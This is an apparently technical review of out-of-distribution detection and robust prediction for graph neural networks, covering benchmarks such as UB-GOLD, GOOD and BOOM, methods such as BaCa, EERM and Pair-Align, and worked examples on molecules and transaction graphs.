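| Kernel with outlier detector | WL-SVM 57.6% (12.0), PK-iF 53.7% (13.5), WL-iF 52.9% (13.9), PK-SVM 52.7% (13.8) |
| Contrastive encoder with outlier detector | GCL-iF 61.5% (10.6), GCL-SVM 61.3% (10.8), IG-SVM 52.1% (14.0), IG-iF 50.4% (13.8) |
| GNN for anomaly detection | SIGNET 75.9% (3.4), OCGTL 73.1% (5.4), CVTGAD 71.1% (3.7), OCGIN 66.0% (7.3), GLADC 65.5% (7.0), GLocalKD 64.3% (8.7) |
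| GNN for OOD detection | GOOD-D 71.1% (4.1), GOODAT 61.9% (9.4), AAGOD 61.5% (9.9), GraphDE 60.4% (10.6) |

The three methods with the highest average AUROC were all designed for anomaly detection, so anyone choosing an OOD detector should try anomaly detection methods too. No method was best on more than 12 datasets. SIGNET, the best method overall, reached only 57.3% on one of the size splits, where GOOD-D reached 68.4%.

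These averages are optimistic. Wang and colleagues tried up to 20 random settings for each method on each dataset and kept those that did best on the test set, to estimate the best performance the method could achieve. A user without labelled OOD graphs could not tune a detector this way.

Results for the same method can also differ greatly between studies. GraphDE scores 94.6% on AIDS → DHFR in UB-GOLD and 62.3% in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. On FreeSolv → ToxCast, GraphCL with Mahalanobis distance scores 60.3% in the GOOD-D study and 80.7% in the DGP study, which would put it level with GOOD-D. A difference of a few points between scores from separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

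Wang and colleagues also compared near and far OOD graphs. In one set of tests, near graphs came from an unseen class of the same dataset and far graphs came from another dataset. Most GNN methods detected the far graphs more easily, and the gap was especially large for GOOD-D and GraphDE. Good results on dataset pairs may therefore be a poor guide to performance on new classes from a familiar source. In another test, they defined near and far by graph size, and the GNN anomaly detectors did much worse than the two-step methods, which include the kernels.

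Wang and colleagues replaced the clean training data with mixtures containing 10%, 20% or 30% OOD graphs, and most methods generally got worse at detection as that share rose. GLADC's performance did not drop much on any dataset, while OCGTL's dropped sharply on PROTEINS.

### Size and atom types as cues

Two collections of molecules may differ in their typical number of atoms or in which elements they contain, and a detector could use either difference to separate them without capturing more of their structure. The most direct check is to score the test graphs by size alone and then by their mix of elements alone. If either score does about as well as the detector, the test is too easy to support claims about structural novelty.

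UB-GOLD's splits within datasets provide some evidence about size. DrugOOD, like GOOD, is a benchmark of shifted data. IC50 and EC50 both measure a compound's potency.

| Split | WL-SVM | GCL-SVM | OCGTL | SIGNET | GOOD-D | GOODAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugOOD IC50, size | 90.8% | 24.4% | 97.4% | 81.4% | 50.7% | 27.8% |
| DrugOOD EC50, scaffold | 86.0% | 31.3% | 94.2% | 74.7% | 58.3% | 41.9% |
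| DrugOOD EC50, protein target | 48.4% | 47.8% | 69.3% | 83.0% | 65.6% | 55.8% |
| GOOD-HIV, size | 66.1% | 26.7% | 96.3% | 91.9% | 74.1% | 29.2% |
| GOOD-ZINC, size | 50.6% | 52.6% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 68.4% | 52.5% |

On the first split, a simple kernel detector reaches 90.8%, well ahead of GOOD-D. GCL-SVM and GOODAT score far below 50%, so they also detect a difference between the two groups, but they rank the OOD molecules as more normal than the in-distribution ones. Reversing their scores would give 75.6% and 72.2%. The DrugOOD scaffold split shows a similar pattern, which suggests that its new scaffolds also differ in size. On the split by protein target, the kernel does no better than chance.

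The formula for GOOD-D's node-level loss shows how size can enter a score. If a node has similarity t to each of the other n − 1 nodes in its graph, the loss is

ℓ = (t − s)/τ + log(n − 1).

Doubling a molecule from 20 atoms to 40 therefore raises the loss by log(39/19), or 0.72, even if the two views agree just as well. This dependence on size helps detection when the OOD graphs are larger than the ID graphs and hurts it when they are smaller. The other two levels can strengthen or offset the effect.

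The evidence is less clear for the ten dataset pairs. None of the six kernel detectors exceeded 54.3% on any pair, which may suggest that simple structural cues are not enough to separate the datasets. However, Liu and colleagues note that these detectors fail to capture feature information, so their low scores are little evidence about whether atom types separate them. On AIDS → DHFR, the kernels stay near 51% while GraphCL exceeds 93%, probably because of the node features. A score of 99% on that pair is therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognize subtle novelty.

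The kernels can also miss structural differences. In IMDB-M → IMDB-B, the only node features are computed from the links, yet an InfoGraph encoder with Mahalanobis distance reaches 81.4% and the best kernel detector only 52.3%. A pair may therefore have easy cues even when a kernel detector fails on it, so the check with size and elements alone is still needed.

### PGR-MOOD: prototypes for molecules

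A laboratory may be able to use a diffusion model pretrained on molecules, which generates a molecule by gradually removing noise. One way to detect an OOD molecule is to reconstruct it with the model and measure how much it changes, but this requires a slow generation process for every test molecule. PGR-MOOD moves the generation to an earlier stage. As Cai and colleagues describe it, the method has three steps:

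1. Perturb the parameters of the pretrained model so that it generates artificial OOD molecules.
2. Generate prototypes, guiding them towards the ID molecules and away from the artificial OOD ones.
3. Compare each test molecule with the prototypes.

The comparison uses Fused Gromov–Wasserstein similarity, which is based on the best match between two molecules' atoms, considering both the atoms' features and the relations between them. Familiar atoms in an unfamiliar arrangement can therefore receive a low similarity, whereas a simple average over the atoms might miss the difference. A small novel group can still be hard to detect because, if all atoms have equal weight, three unusual atoms in a molecule of 30 directly affect only a tenth of the match.

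PGR-MOOD also depends on how well the artificial molecules represent the real shift. UB-GOLD leaves out PGR-MOOD because the method relies on a pretrained model for one domain, which would make the comparison unfair.

### Detectors that adapt to the test graphs

Some detectors keep learning from unlabelled graphs during testing. GOODAT, from 2024, leaves the pretrained GNN unchanged and learns a mask that selects an informative part of each test graph. It does not need the original training data. SIGOOD, a more recent method, adds a learned prompt to the test graph and refines the prompt over several rounds by comparing the energies of the original and prompted versions.

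Hou, Liu and colleagues, in *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries*, adjust the scores instead. Their method, BaCa, works on one batch of test graphs at a time:

1. Score each graph with the pretrained model, and divide the batch into presumed ID and presumed OOD graphs.
2. Estimate a graphon (a function giving link probabilities) for the graphs in each group.
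3. Blend pairs of graphons from the same group, and generate artificial graphs of varying sizes from the blends.
4. Store representations in an ID dictionary and an OOD dictionary, each of limited length.
5. Compare each test graph with the most similar entries in both dictionaries. Similarity to the OOD entries raises its score, and similarity to the ID entries lowers it.

The comparison in the last step has weights of its own, which BaCa trains during testing with the presumed labels.

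Hou and colleagues want the dictionaries to contain graphs near the boundary between ID and OOD. But their stated rule adds a graph to the OOD dictionary only if it scores higher than the entry closest to the boundary. If new entries replace that one, the dictionary will gradually fill with the graphs that are most clearly OOD.

The best measure of what adaptation gains is the comparison with the same model's unadjusted scores, which Hou and colleagues report for four pairs:

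| Pair | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BZR → COX2 | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| PTC-MR → MUTAG | 77.6% | 86.5% |
| AIDS → DHFR | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| ENZYMES → PROTEINS | 63.1% | 67.1% |

The gain averages 3.7 points, but most of it comes from the PTC-MR → MUTAG pair, which has very few test graphs. Calibration adds four points on the protein pair, but detection there remains weak.

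Comparisons with other methods are less reliable because they combine results from several papers. These are averages over the ten pairs:

| Detector | Needs ID class labels | Adapts to test graphs | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphDE | Yes | No | 69.0% |
| GOODAT | No | Yes | 76.9% |
| AAGOD with GraphCL | No | No | 79.0% |
| GOOD-D | No | No | 80.7% |
| SEGO | No | No | 84.5% |
| BaCa | No | Yes | 85.3% |
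| DGP with GraphCL | Yes | No | 87.0% |

Access to test graphs does not guarantee better detection, since GOODAT does worse than GOOD-D. BaCa's lead over GOOD-D is smaller than Hou and colleagues report, because the values they list for GOOD-D are from its simpler version. Against the full version, BaCa's average lead falls from 6.6 to 4.5 points.

### How the mix of test graphs affects adaptation

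Tests on the ten pairs normally contain equal numbers of ID and OOD graphs, which makes the presumed labels unusually reliable. Suppose the original detector flags 80% of OOD graphs and 20% of ID graphs. In a balanced test, 80% of the presumed OOD graphs are OOD. That share falls to 31% if only 10% of the incoming graphs are OOD, and to 4% if only 1% are. In the 1% case, the OOD dictionary would consist almost entirely of unusual ID graphs, and calibration would raise the scores of other ID graphs like them.

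The opposite problem arises if a laboratory receives a large batch of molecules from a new supplier. When 90% of the graphs are OOD, 69% of the graphs that the same detector presumes to be ID are also OOD. Calibration would then make the new molecules look more like ID data to the detector.

The order of the graphs also matters. Hou and colleagues show that BaCa's AUROC on PTC-MR → MUTAG rises over the first 200 rounds of updates, so the earliest graphs benefit least. The same molecule can also receive different scores at different times. As Cai and colleagues point out, the scores depend on the composition of the test data, even if the encoder never changes. A threshold calibrated before the updates may no longer reject the intended share of ID graphs.

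A laboratory can measure this dependence with molecules it already knows to be ID or OOD. It would run the detector with and without updates on streams in which 50%, 10%, 1% and none of the molecules are OOD, shuffle each stream several times, and compare the results. The stream without OOD molecules is the most important for everyday screening, because every flag there is a false alarm. If adaptation raises the number of flags on that stream, one remedy is to fill the ID dictionary with molecules known to be ID and add OOD entries only after a chemist has confirmed them.

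## Keeping predictions accurate under shift

A detector can flag an unfamiliar molecule, but the laboratory may still need to know whether it inhibits the virus. Models trained in the ordinary way (ERM) often make much worse predictions for such molecules than for familiar ones. Researchers have tried to close this gap by changing the training method, changing the network's architecture, and adapting the model once the new data are available.

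### Splitting the same data in three ways

The GOOD benchmark is designed to show how much of the loss comes from each kind of shift. Gui and colleagues choose a property that should not determine the label, such as the number of atoms in a molecule or the language of a Twitch user. They call this property the domain, and split the same dataset in three ways:

- Without shift, they divide the items at random.
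- For covariate shift, they sort the items by domain, so that the training, validation and test data have different domain values.
- For concept shift, each part contains every domain value, but the correlation between domain and label changes.

In the benchmark's coloured-digit dataset under covariate shift, the training digits have five colours, the validation digits a sixth and the test digits a seventh. Under concept shift, each of ten colours usually goes with one digit in the training data, but colour and digit are unrelated in the test data. Gui and colleagues can't alter real molecules this way, so they keep or drop each one with a probability that depends on its domain and label.

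The table gives ERM's results on ID and then OOD test data. The HIV and Twitch results are AUROCs for predicting the label, and the others are accuracies.

| Dataset and domain | No shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, molecule size | 80.9% | 83.7% → 59.9% | 88.1% → 63.3% |
| Digits, colour | 77.3% | 78.0% → 28.6% | 90.0% → 42.9% |
| Motif, background | 92.1% | 92.6% → 68.7% | 92.0% → 81.4% |
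| arXiv, year | 73.0% | 72.7% → 71.1% | 74.8% → 67.3% |
| arXiv, number of links | 73.0% | 77.5% → 58.9% | 75.3% → 63.0% |
| Twitch, language | 68.1% | 70.7% → 49.0% | 80.3% → 57.3% |

The drop depends heavily on the domain, even within one dataset. Under covariate shift, the arXiv classifier loses less than two points on papers from later years but almost 19 on papers with a different number of links. Concept shift can also inflate the ID result. The digit classifier scores 90.0% on ID data, compared with 77.3% without a shift, because it can use the colour to predict the digit.

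### Ten training methods

Gui and colleagues compared ERM with nine methods designed for shifted data. Five of them come from general machine learning:

- GroupDRO minimizes the loss in the worst training environment.
- VREx penalizes differences in loss between environments.
- IRM looks for representations on which the same classifier is best in every environment.
- DANN and Deep Coral make representations from different environments resemble each other.

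The other four methods are designed or adapted for graphs. Mixup trains on blended examples, DIR selects the part of a graph that seems to cause the label, SRGNN brings the training nodes closer to a sample from another distribution, and EERM creates artificial environments.

ERM was the best method on only one of the 34 shifted splits, though it would have come first on only about four if all the methods were equally good. GroupDRO came first on eight splits, VREx on seven and Mixup on six, all of them node-level tasks. GroupDRO beat ERM on 22 splits and did worse on 12, while VREx beat ERM on 21, tied on three and did worse on ten.

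Most gains were small. Excluding four splits scored by error rather than a percentage, the best method beat ERM by a median of 0.7 points. Even that figure is optimistic, because the best method was chosen after seeing the test results.

Some gains were large but did not carry over to other shifts. On HIV molecules split by size, DIR reached 72.6% under concept shift, nine points above ERM, but was almost three points below ERM under covariate shift. Its error in predicting the solubility of molecules was two to three times ERM's.

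How researchers decide when to stop training matters about as much as the method they use. Gui and colleagues saved ERM models during training and chose among them using either ID or OOD validation data. Choosing with OOD data gave better results on 31 of the 34 splits, with a median gain of 0.6 points on the splits measured in percentages. On HIV molecules split by size under concept shift, the result rose from 44.8% to 63.3%.

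### Molecules with extreme properties

Laboratories often want molecules with property values beyond those of any known molecule. In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) therefore hold out molecules by the value to be predicted instead of by size or scaffold. They estimate how common each value is and put the molecules with the rarest values, usually the highest and lowest, in the OOD test set. The main benchmark has ten computed properties, such as heat capacity.

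The paper describes this as a concept shift, but it is closer to a covariate shift under the strict definitions of Gui and colleagues, because only the mix of molecules changes between training and testing, while each molecule's computed property stays the same.

None of the 15 models did well on every property. GotenNet, a GNN that uses 3D distances between atoms, had the lowest OOD error on seven of the ten properties. Its OOD error was on average three times its ID error, but the ratio ranged from 1.2 for zero-point vibrational energy to 6.8 for dipole moment.

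Antoniuk and colleagues also measure correlation separately for the highest and lowest values, then average the two R² values, where 1 is a perfect correlation. GotenNet scored 0.999 for vibrational energy but 0.03 for the HOMO–LUMO gap, an electronic property on which no model exceeded 0.28. The researchers suggest that the models' inputs lack explicit information about electrons.

In models that failed, predictions typically levelled off near the edge of the training range. Such a model may still identify extreme molecules, which helps in choosing candidates for a more demanding calculation, but the values it predicts for them are too moderate.

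Pretraining did not reliably reduce OOD error. Three language models that read molecules as text had 12% to 35% lower ID error after pretraining, but their OOD error hardly changed. Pretraining Chemprop, a standard GNN for molecules, on a different property helped when the two properties were strongly correlated and hurt when their correlation was below 0.35. The pretraining data included the OOD test molecules' values for the other property, which help predict the target property when the two are strongly correlated. A laboratory without those values would probably benefit less.

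Adding OOD molecules to the training set improved predictions for other OOD molecules on seven of eight properties. This requires first measuring or computing the properties of some extreme molecules, which may be the hardest part of the search.

BOOM also shows that a model with a small gap between ID and OOD error can be less accurate than one with a large gap. On a dataset of measured lipophilicity (how readily a compound dissolves in fat), the Regression Transformer's error rose only from 1.14 on ID data to 1.16 on OOD data. Chemprop's error more than doubled, from 0.46 to 1.05, but was still lower on both sets.

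### Industrial graphs that change over time

Testing on a random split can greatly overstate how well a model will do on later data. *GraphLand* (Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) compares random and temporal splits of the same industrial graphs, with half of the nodes used for training in both cases. It also tests an inductive version of the temporal split, in which later nodes are absent from the training graph. The results below are for a network that uses attention over each node's neighbours.

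| Task | Measure | Random | Temporal | Temporal, inductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category of a fashion product | Accuracy | 79.3% | 63.3% | 59.5% |
| Home region of a social network user | Accuracy | 50.1% | 25.1% | 17.2% |
| Topic of a website | Accuracy | 50.6% | 39.2% | 38.8% |
| Fraudulent websites | Average precision | 19.7% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| Click rate on advertisements | R² | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

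The first three drops are substantial, and hiding the later nodes made the first two larger. The click-rate result shows that later data are not always harder to predict.

Fraud is rarer in the temporal test data, so the drop in average precision from 19.7% on the random split to 12.0% on the temporal split does not show that the network became worse at ranking fraudulent websites. A random ranking would have an average precision of 0.66% on the random split and 0.15% on the temporal one, so the network scored about 30 times the chance level on the random split and about 80 times on the temporal split.

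Simple models can also predict better than GNNs under shift. In an inductive test of predicting which workers on a crowdsourcing platform had been banned, gradient-boosted decision trees with summary statistics of each node's neighbours reached an average precision of 45.5%, while the best GNN reached 32.4%. Bazhenov and colleagues recommend retraining GNNs frequently until more robust methods exist.

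### The assumption behind invariant learning

Invariant learning assumes that part of the input has the same relation to the label in every environment, and that this part is enough to predict the label well. In GOOD's Motif dataset, each graph is a small motif (a house, cycle or crane) attached to a background such as a wheel or ladder. The motif determines the label, so a robust model should ignore the background.

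Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, so a rule based on the motif is 80% accurate in every environment. A rule based on the background is 95% accurate in one training environment and 85% in another. ERM selects the background rule because it averages 90%. If the correlation reverses in the test data, that rule might be only 10% accurate.

A method in the style of VREx minimizes

variance of the error across environments + β × mean error.

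The motif rule has no variance and a mean error of 0.2, so its total is 0.2β. The background rule has errors of 0.05 and 0.15, so its total is 0.0025 + 0.1β. The motif rule has the lower total if β is below 0.025.

| Training environments | Accuracy of the background rule | Motif rule wins if |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly different | 95% and 85% | β < 0.025 |
| Almost alike | 91% and 89% | β < 0.001 |
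| Unlabelled, so divided at random | 90% and 90% | Never |

The penalty therefore needs environments that differ in the misleading correlation, and labels that identify each item's environment. GOOD's concept splits provide the labels, but Gui and colleagues gave the training environments similar correlations to keep the test shift large. This may be one reason VREx barely improved on ERM when the background correlation changed (81.6% against 81.4%).

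### EERM: generated environments for nodes

Node-level data often consist of a single graph from one environment. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, therefore generate artificial environments. Their method, explore-to-extrapolate risk minimization (EERM), repeats four steps:

1. Several generators each add or delete edges in the training graph, within a limit. The labels stay the same.
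2. The GNN makes predictions on each edited graph, which gives one loss per graph.
3. The generators learn to make these losses differ as much as possible. They use REINFORCE, a trial-and-error method that can handle all-or-nothing edits.
4. The GNN learns to reduce the variance of the losses plus β times their mean.

Wu and colleagues motivate the penalty with a linear example about predicting a paper's subfield. The venue x₁ is a stable clue. The citation index x₂ is unstable, because it depends on both the subfield and the environment. Without neighbours, the example reduces to

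y = x₁ + n₁ and x₂ = y + n₂ + ε,

where n₁ and n₂ are noise with variance 1, and ε is extra noise whose variance s depends on the environment. The model predicts (1 − t)x₁ + tx₂, so t is the weight on the unstable clue. Its mean squared error is (1 − t)² + t²(1 + s).

Suppose that s is 0 in one training environment and 2 in the other, and that it rises to 10 after deployment.

| Training | Weight on x₂ | Mean error in training | Error after deployment |
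|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Penalty with β = 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 1.21 |
| Penalty with β = 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Stable clue only | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The penalty reduces the reliance on the citation index but does not remove it. The remaining reliance helps at s = 10, because the index still contains some information. Using the stable clue alone is better once s exceeds about 12, but its error in the training environments is 50% higher than ERM's, so it is a poor choice if the shift never occurs.

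Wu and colleagues prove that minimizing the variance alone makes the model give the stable clue full weight, provided the distribution of x₁ varies between environments. If it doesn't, a model that predicts zero for every paper also has the same error in every environment, so the mean has to stay in the objective.

EERM's generators edit only edges, so they cannot simulate a change in account ages or vocabulary. EERM also keeps the original labels after these edits, but those labels are doubtful if a payment is fraudulent because of the accounts it links to.

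The evidence for EERM is mixed. Its inventors report that it consistently outperforms ERM on OOD data. In the GOOD benchmark, it did better than ERM on three splits, tied on one, did worse on six and ran out of memory on the four arXiv splits. Guo and colleagues tested it with seven architectures on datasets from the original EERM study. It beat ERM in ten of 28 comparisons and again ran out of memory on arXiv. They chose settings using only ID data, which may account for part of the disagreement.

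### GSAT: selecting a subgraph

For whole graphs, a method can try to find the motif directly. GSAT, from 2022, learns a probability p of keeping each edge. During training it drops edges at random according to these probabilities, and the classifier sees what is left. Each edge adds a penalty of

p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)),

where r is a default probability. With r = 0.5, an edge that GSAT keeps half the time costs nothing, and one that it always keeps costs 0.69. Keeping all six edges of a house costs 4.2, while keeping a 20-edge background costs 13.9. If the house is enough to predict the label, the cheapest solution is to preserve the house and let the background become noisy.

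GSAT doesn't need environment labels, but its penalty favours small clues rather than stable ones. A background that correlates with the label and is recognizable from two or three edges could incur a smaller penalty than the house motif. Some backgrounds also remain recognizable after random edge deletion. A star that loses half its edges still has one node with many links, so the classifier can recognize it without incurring any penalty.

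CIGA, also from 2022, selects a subgraph too, but it is trained to select parts that resemble one another across graphs of the same class. This helps if houses appear on many backgrounds. But if nearly every house is on a wheel, the wheels also resemble one another, and the training does little to stop CIGA from selecting them.

### What the architecture contributes

Guo and colleagues used ordinary training and changed one part of a GCN at a time. They tested each version on 11 node-level splits from GOOD, five with covariate shift and six with concept shift. The table gives the average change in OOD performance, in points.

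| Change to the GCN | Covariate shift | Concept shift | Splits improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention over neighbours | +0.4 | +1.5 | 10 of 11 |
| All averaging first, then transformation | +0.4 | −0.7 | 5 of 11 |
| Transformation first, then all averaging | +0.2 | +2.0 | 9 of 11 |
| The same, with nodes keeping part of their own output | +0.7 | +2.3 | 9 of 11 |

Removing the final linear layer also helped on eight of the 11 splits. The gains are modest but more consistent than those of most special training methods. However, the version in the last row lost 3.7 points under covariate shift on arXiv papers split by number of links.

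Guo and colleagues explain the benefit of attention through the information bottleneck, the principle that TIDE also uses. Their proof covers a related form of attention, and they only conjecture that the result extends to the graph attention network they tested.

DGAT combines attention with transformation before averaging. It had the best OOD result on nine of the 11 splits, but its average lead over the runner-up on those nine was only 0.4 points. On Elliptic, a financial network split by time, DGAT scored 73.1%, compared with 50.9% for a GCN without the final linear layer. Training the same GCN with EERM raised its score only to 54.0%, so changing the architecture helped far more on this dataset than changing the training objective.

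### Reweighting edges to match a new graph

A model can be adapted to a new graph once that graph is available, even without labels. StruRW and Pair-Align do this by using the new graph during training. They address changes in how the classes link to each other when the features typical of each class stay the same. Suppose a training graph has 500 papers on artificial intelligence (AI) and 500 on databases, while the new graph has 200 on AI and 1,000 on databases. Every paper has ten links. The table gives the average share of a paper's neighbours that are about AI, before and after reweighting the training edges.

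| Field of the paper | Training graph | New graph | After StruRW | After Pair-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 80% | 50% | 83% | 50% |
| Databases | 20% | 10% | 36% | 10% |

A network trained on the original graph learns that an AI paper has mostly AI neighbours, which is no longer true. StruRW gives each training edge the weight

(probability of a link between the two classes in the new graph) / (the same probability in the training graph).

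For two AI papers, the probabilities are 5/200 and 8/500, so the weight is their ratio, 1.56. For an AI paper and a database paper, the weight is 1.25. This correction works for weighted averages if the class sizes and the number of links stay the same. In this example, though, AI papers have fallen from half to a sixth of the total, and StruRW makes the mismatch worse for both fields.

Pair-Align instead compares the neighbours' classes directly. An AI paper's links to AI papers get a weight of 50/80, or 0.625, and its links to database papers get 50/20, or 2.5. These weights reproduce the new mix exactly. Pair-Align also reweights the classes in the training loss, here by 1/3 for AI papers and 5/3 for database papers.

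The classes in the new graph are unknown, so both methods start from the model's predictions. Suppose the new graph has two classes of equal size and every link joins nodes of the same class. If the model mislabels 20% of nodes independently, only 68% of links will appear to join nodes of the same class. Reweighting by that estimate would train the model for mixed neighbourhoods that don't exist in the new graph. Pair-Align corrects for such mistakes using the model's error rates on labelled data, but those rates may differ on the new graph.

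### Changing the graph or the model at test time

GTrans (2023) edits the new graph and leaves the trained model unchanged. It slightly adjusts the features and changes a limited number of edges so that each node's representation stays similar when some edges are randomly removed, but differs from the representation computed from shuffled features. It needs neither the training data nor labels for the new graph.

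Later methods mostly change how the model uses neighbours. Matcha (2025) adjusts how much weight the model gives to neighbours at each distance, which suits graphs whose homophily or number of links has changed. It chooses the weights so that nodes with the same predicted class form tighter clusters. TSA (2025) reweights neighbours at test time and accounts for the uncertainty of the predictions.

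All these methods optimize something other than accuracy, and the two can come apart.

| Method | What it needs | When it can make predictions worse |
|---|---|---|
| StruRW | Labelled training graph and unlabelled new graph | Class sizes change, or many predicted labels are wrong |
| Pair-Align | Labelled training graph and unlabelled new graph | The model makes different kinds of mistakes on the new graph |
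| GTrans | Trained model and unlabelled new graph | Predictions are stable but wrong |
| Matcha | Trained model and unlabelled new graph | Tight clusters contain several true classes |
| TSA | Trained model, unlabelled new graph and link statistics from training | Wrong predictions look certain |

None of them can correct a pure concept shift, because the unlabelled inputs look the same as before. An adaptation that tightens clusters may also pull a node from a new class into the nearest known class. The classifier would have mislabelled this node anyway, but its prediction may now be too confident for a detector to flag.

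### From a baseline to abstention

A sensible start is to train a graph convolutional network and a graph attention network with empirical risk minimization (ERM), and boosted trees on features that include neighbour statistics. The shop would test all three on a random split and a temporal split of the same size. If performance differs little between the two splits, a more elaborate method can add little.

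Settings have to be chosen without labels from the future. The shop can train on its oldest payments, use a later month to choose the settings, and keep the most recent labelled month for the final test. A laboratory can do the same with separate groups of scaffolds. Both would then be choosing settings on shifted data, which helped in almost every split of the GOOD benchmark. They should choose the settings with the best OOD accuracy, not the smallest gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy, because a model that does poorly on both can have a small gap.

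Predicting a model's accuracy on an unlabelled graph is not yet a substitute for measuring it on labelled data. *Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2024) describes such prediction as a very young research topic. Labelling even 200 random items from the new data is more informative. If the true accuracy is 80%, the resulting estimate has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points.

Invariant training is worth trying if the data come with environment labels and the shortcuts ERM learns work better in some environments than in others. GroupDRO and VREx are reasonable first choices because they change only the loss. Either should replace ERM only if its improvement over ERM on an environment left out of training is larger than the usual variation between runs.

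If an unlabelled new graph is available, the shop can then try adaptation and compare accuracy on the labelled sample before and after. Edge reweighting makes sense when the mix of neighbours has changed, but not when the main change is in the features. The original model should stay in use for detection until the adapted model has passed its own detection tests. Switching to the adapted model also requires a new threshold, because adaptation changes the scores.

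The remaining option is to abstain on flagged inputs and send them to a reviewer or the laboratory. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 molecules are OOD, and that the classifier is 85% accurate on ID molecules and 50% on OOD ones. Its overall accuracy is 81.5%. If a detector flags 5% of the ID molecules and 60% of the OOD ones, and the flagged molecules are as hard to classify as the rest of their group, accuracy on the accepted molecules rises to 83.4%, but the laboratory has to test the 1,050 flagged molecules. Raising OOD accuracy from 50% to 70% without abstaining would give an overall accuracy of 83.5% with no extra tests. Doing both would give 84.3% on the accepted molecules.
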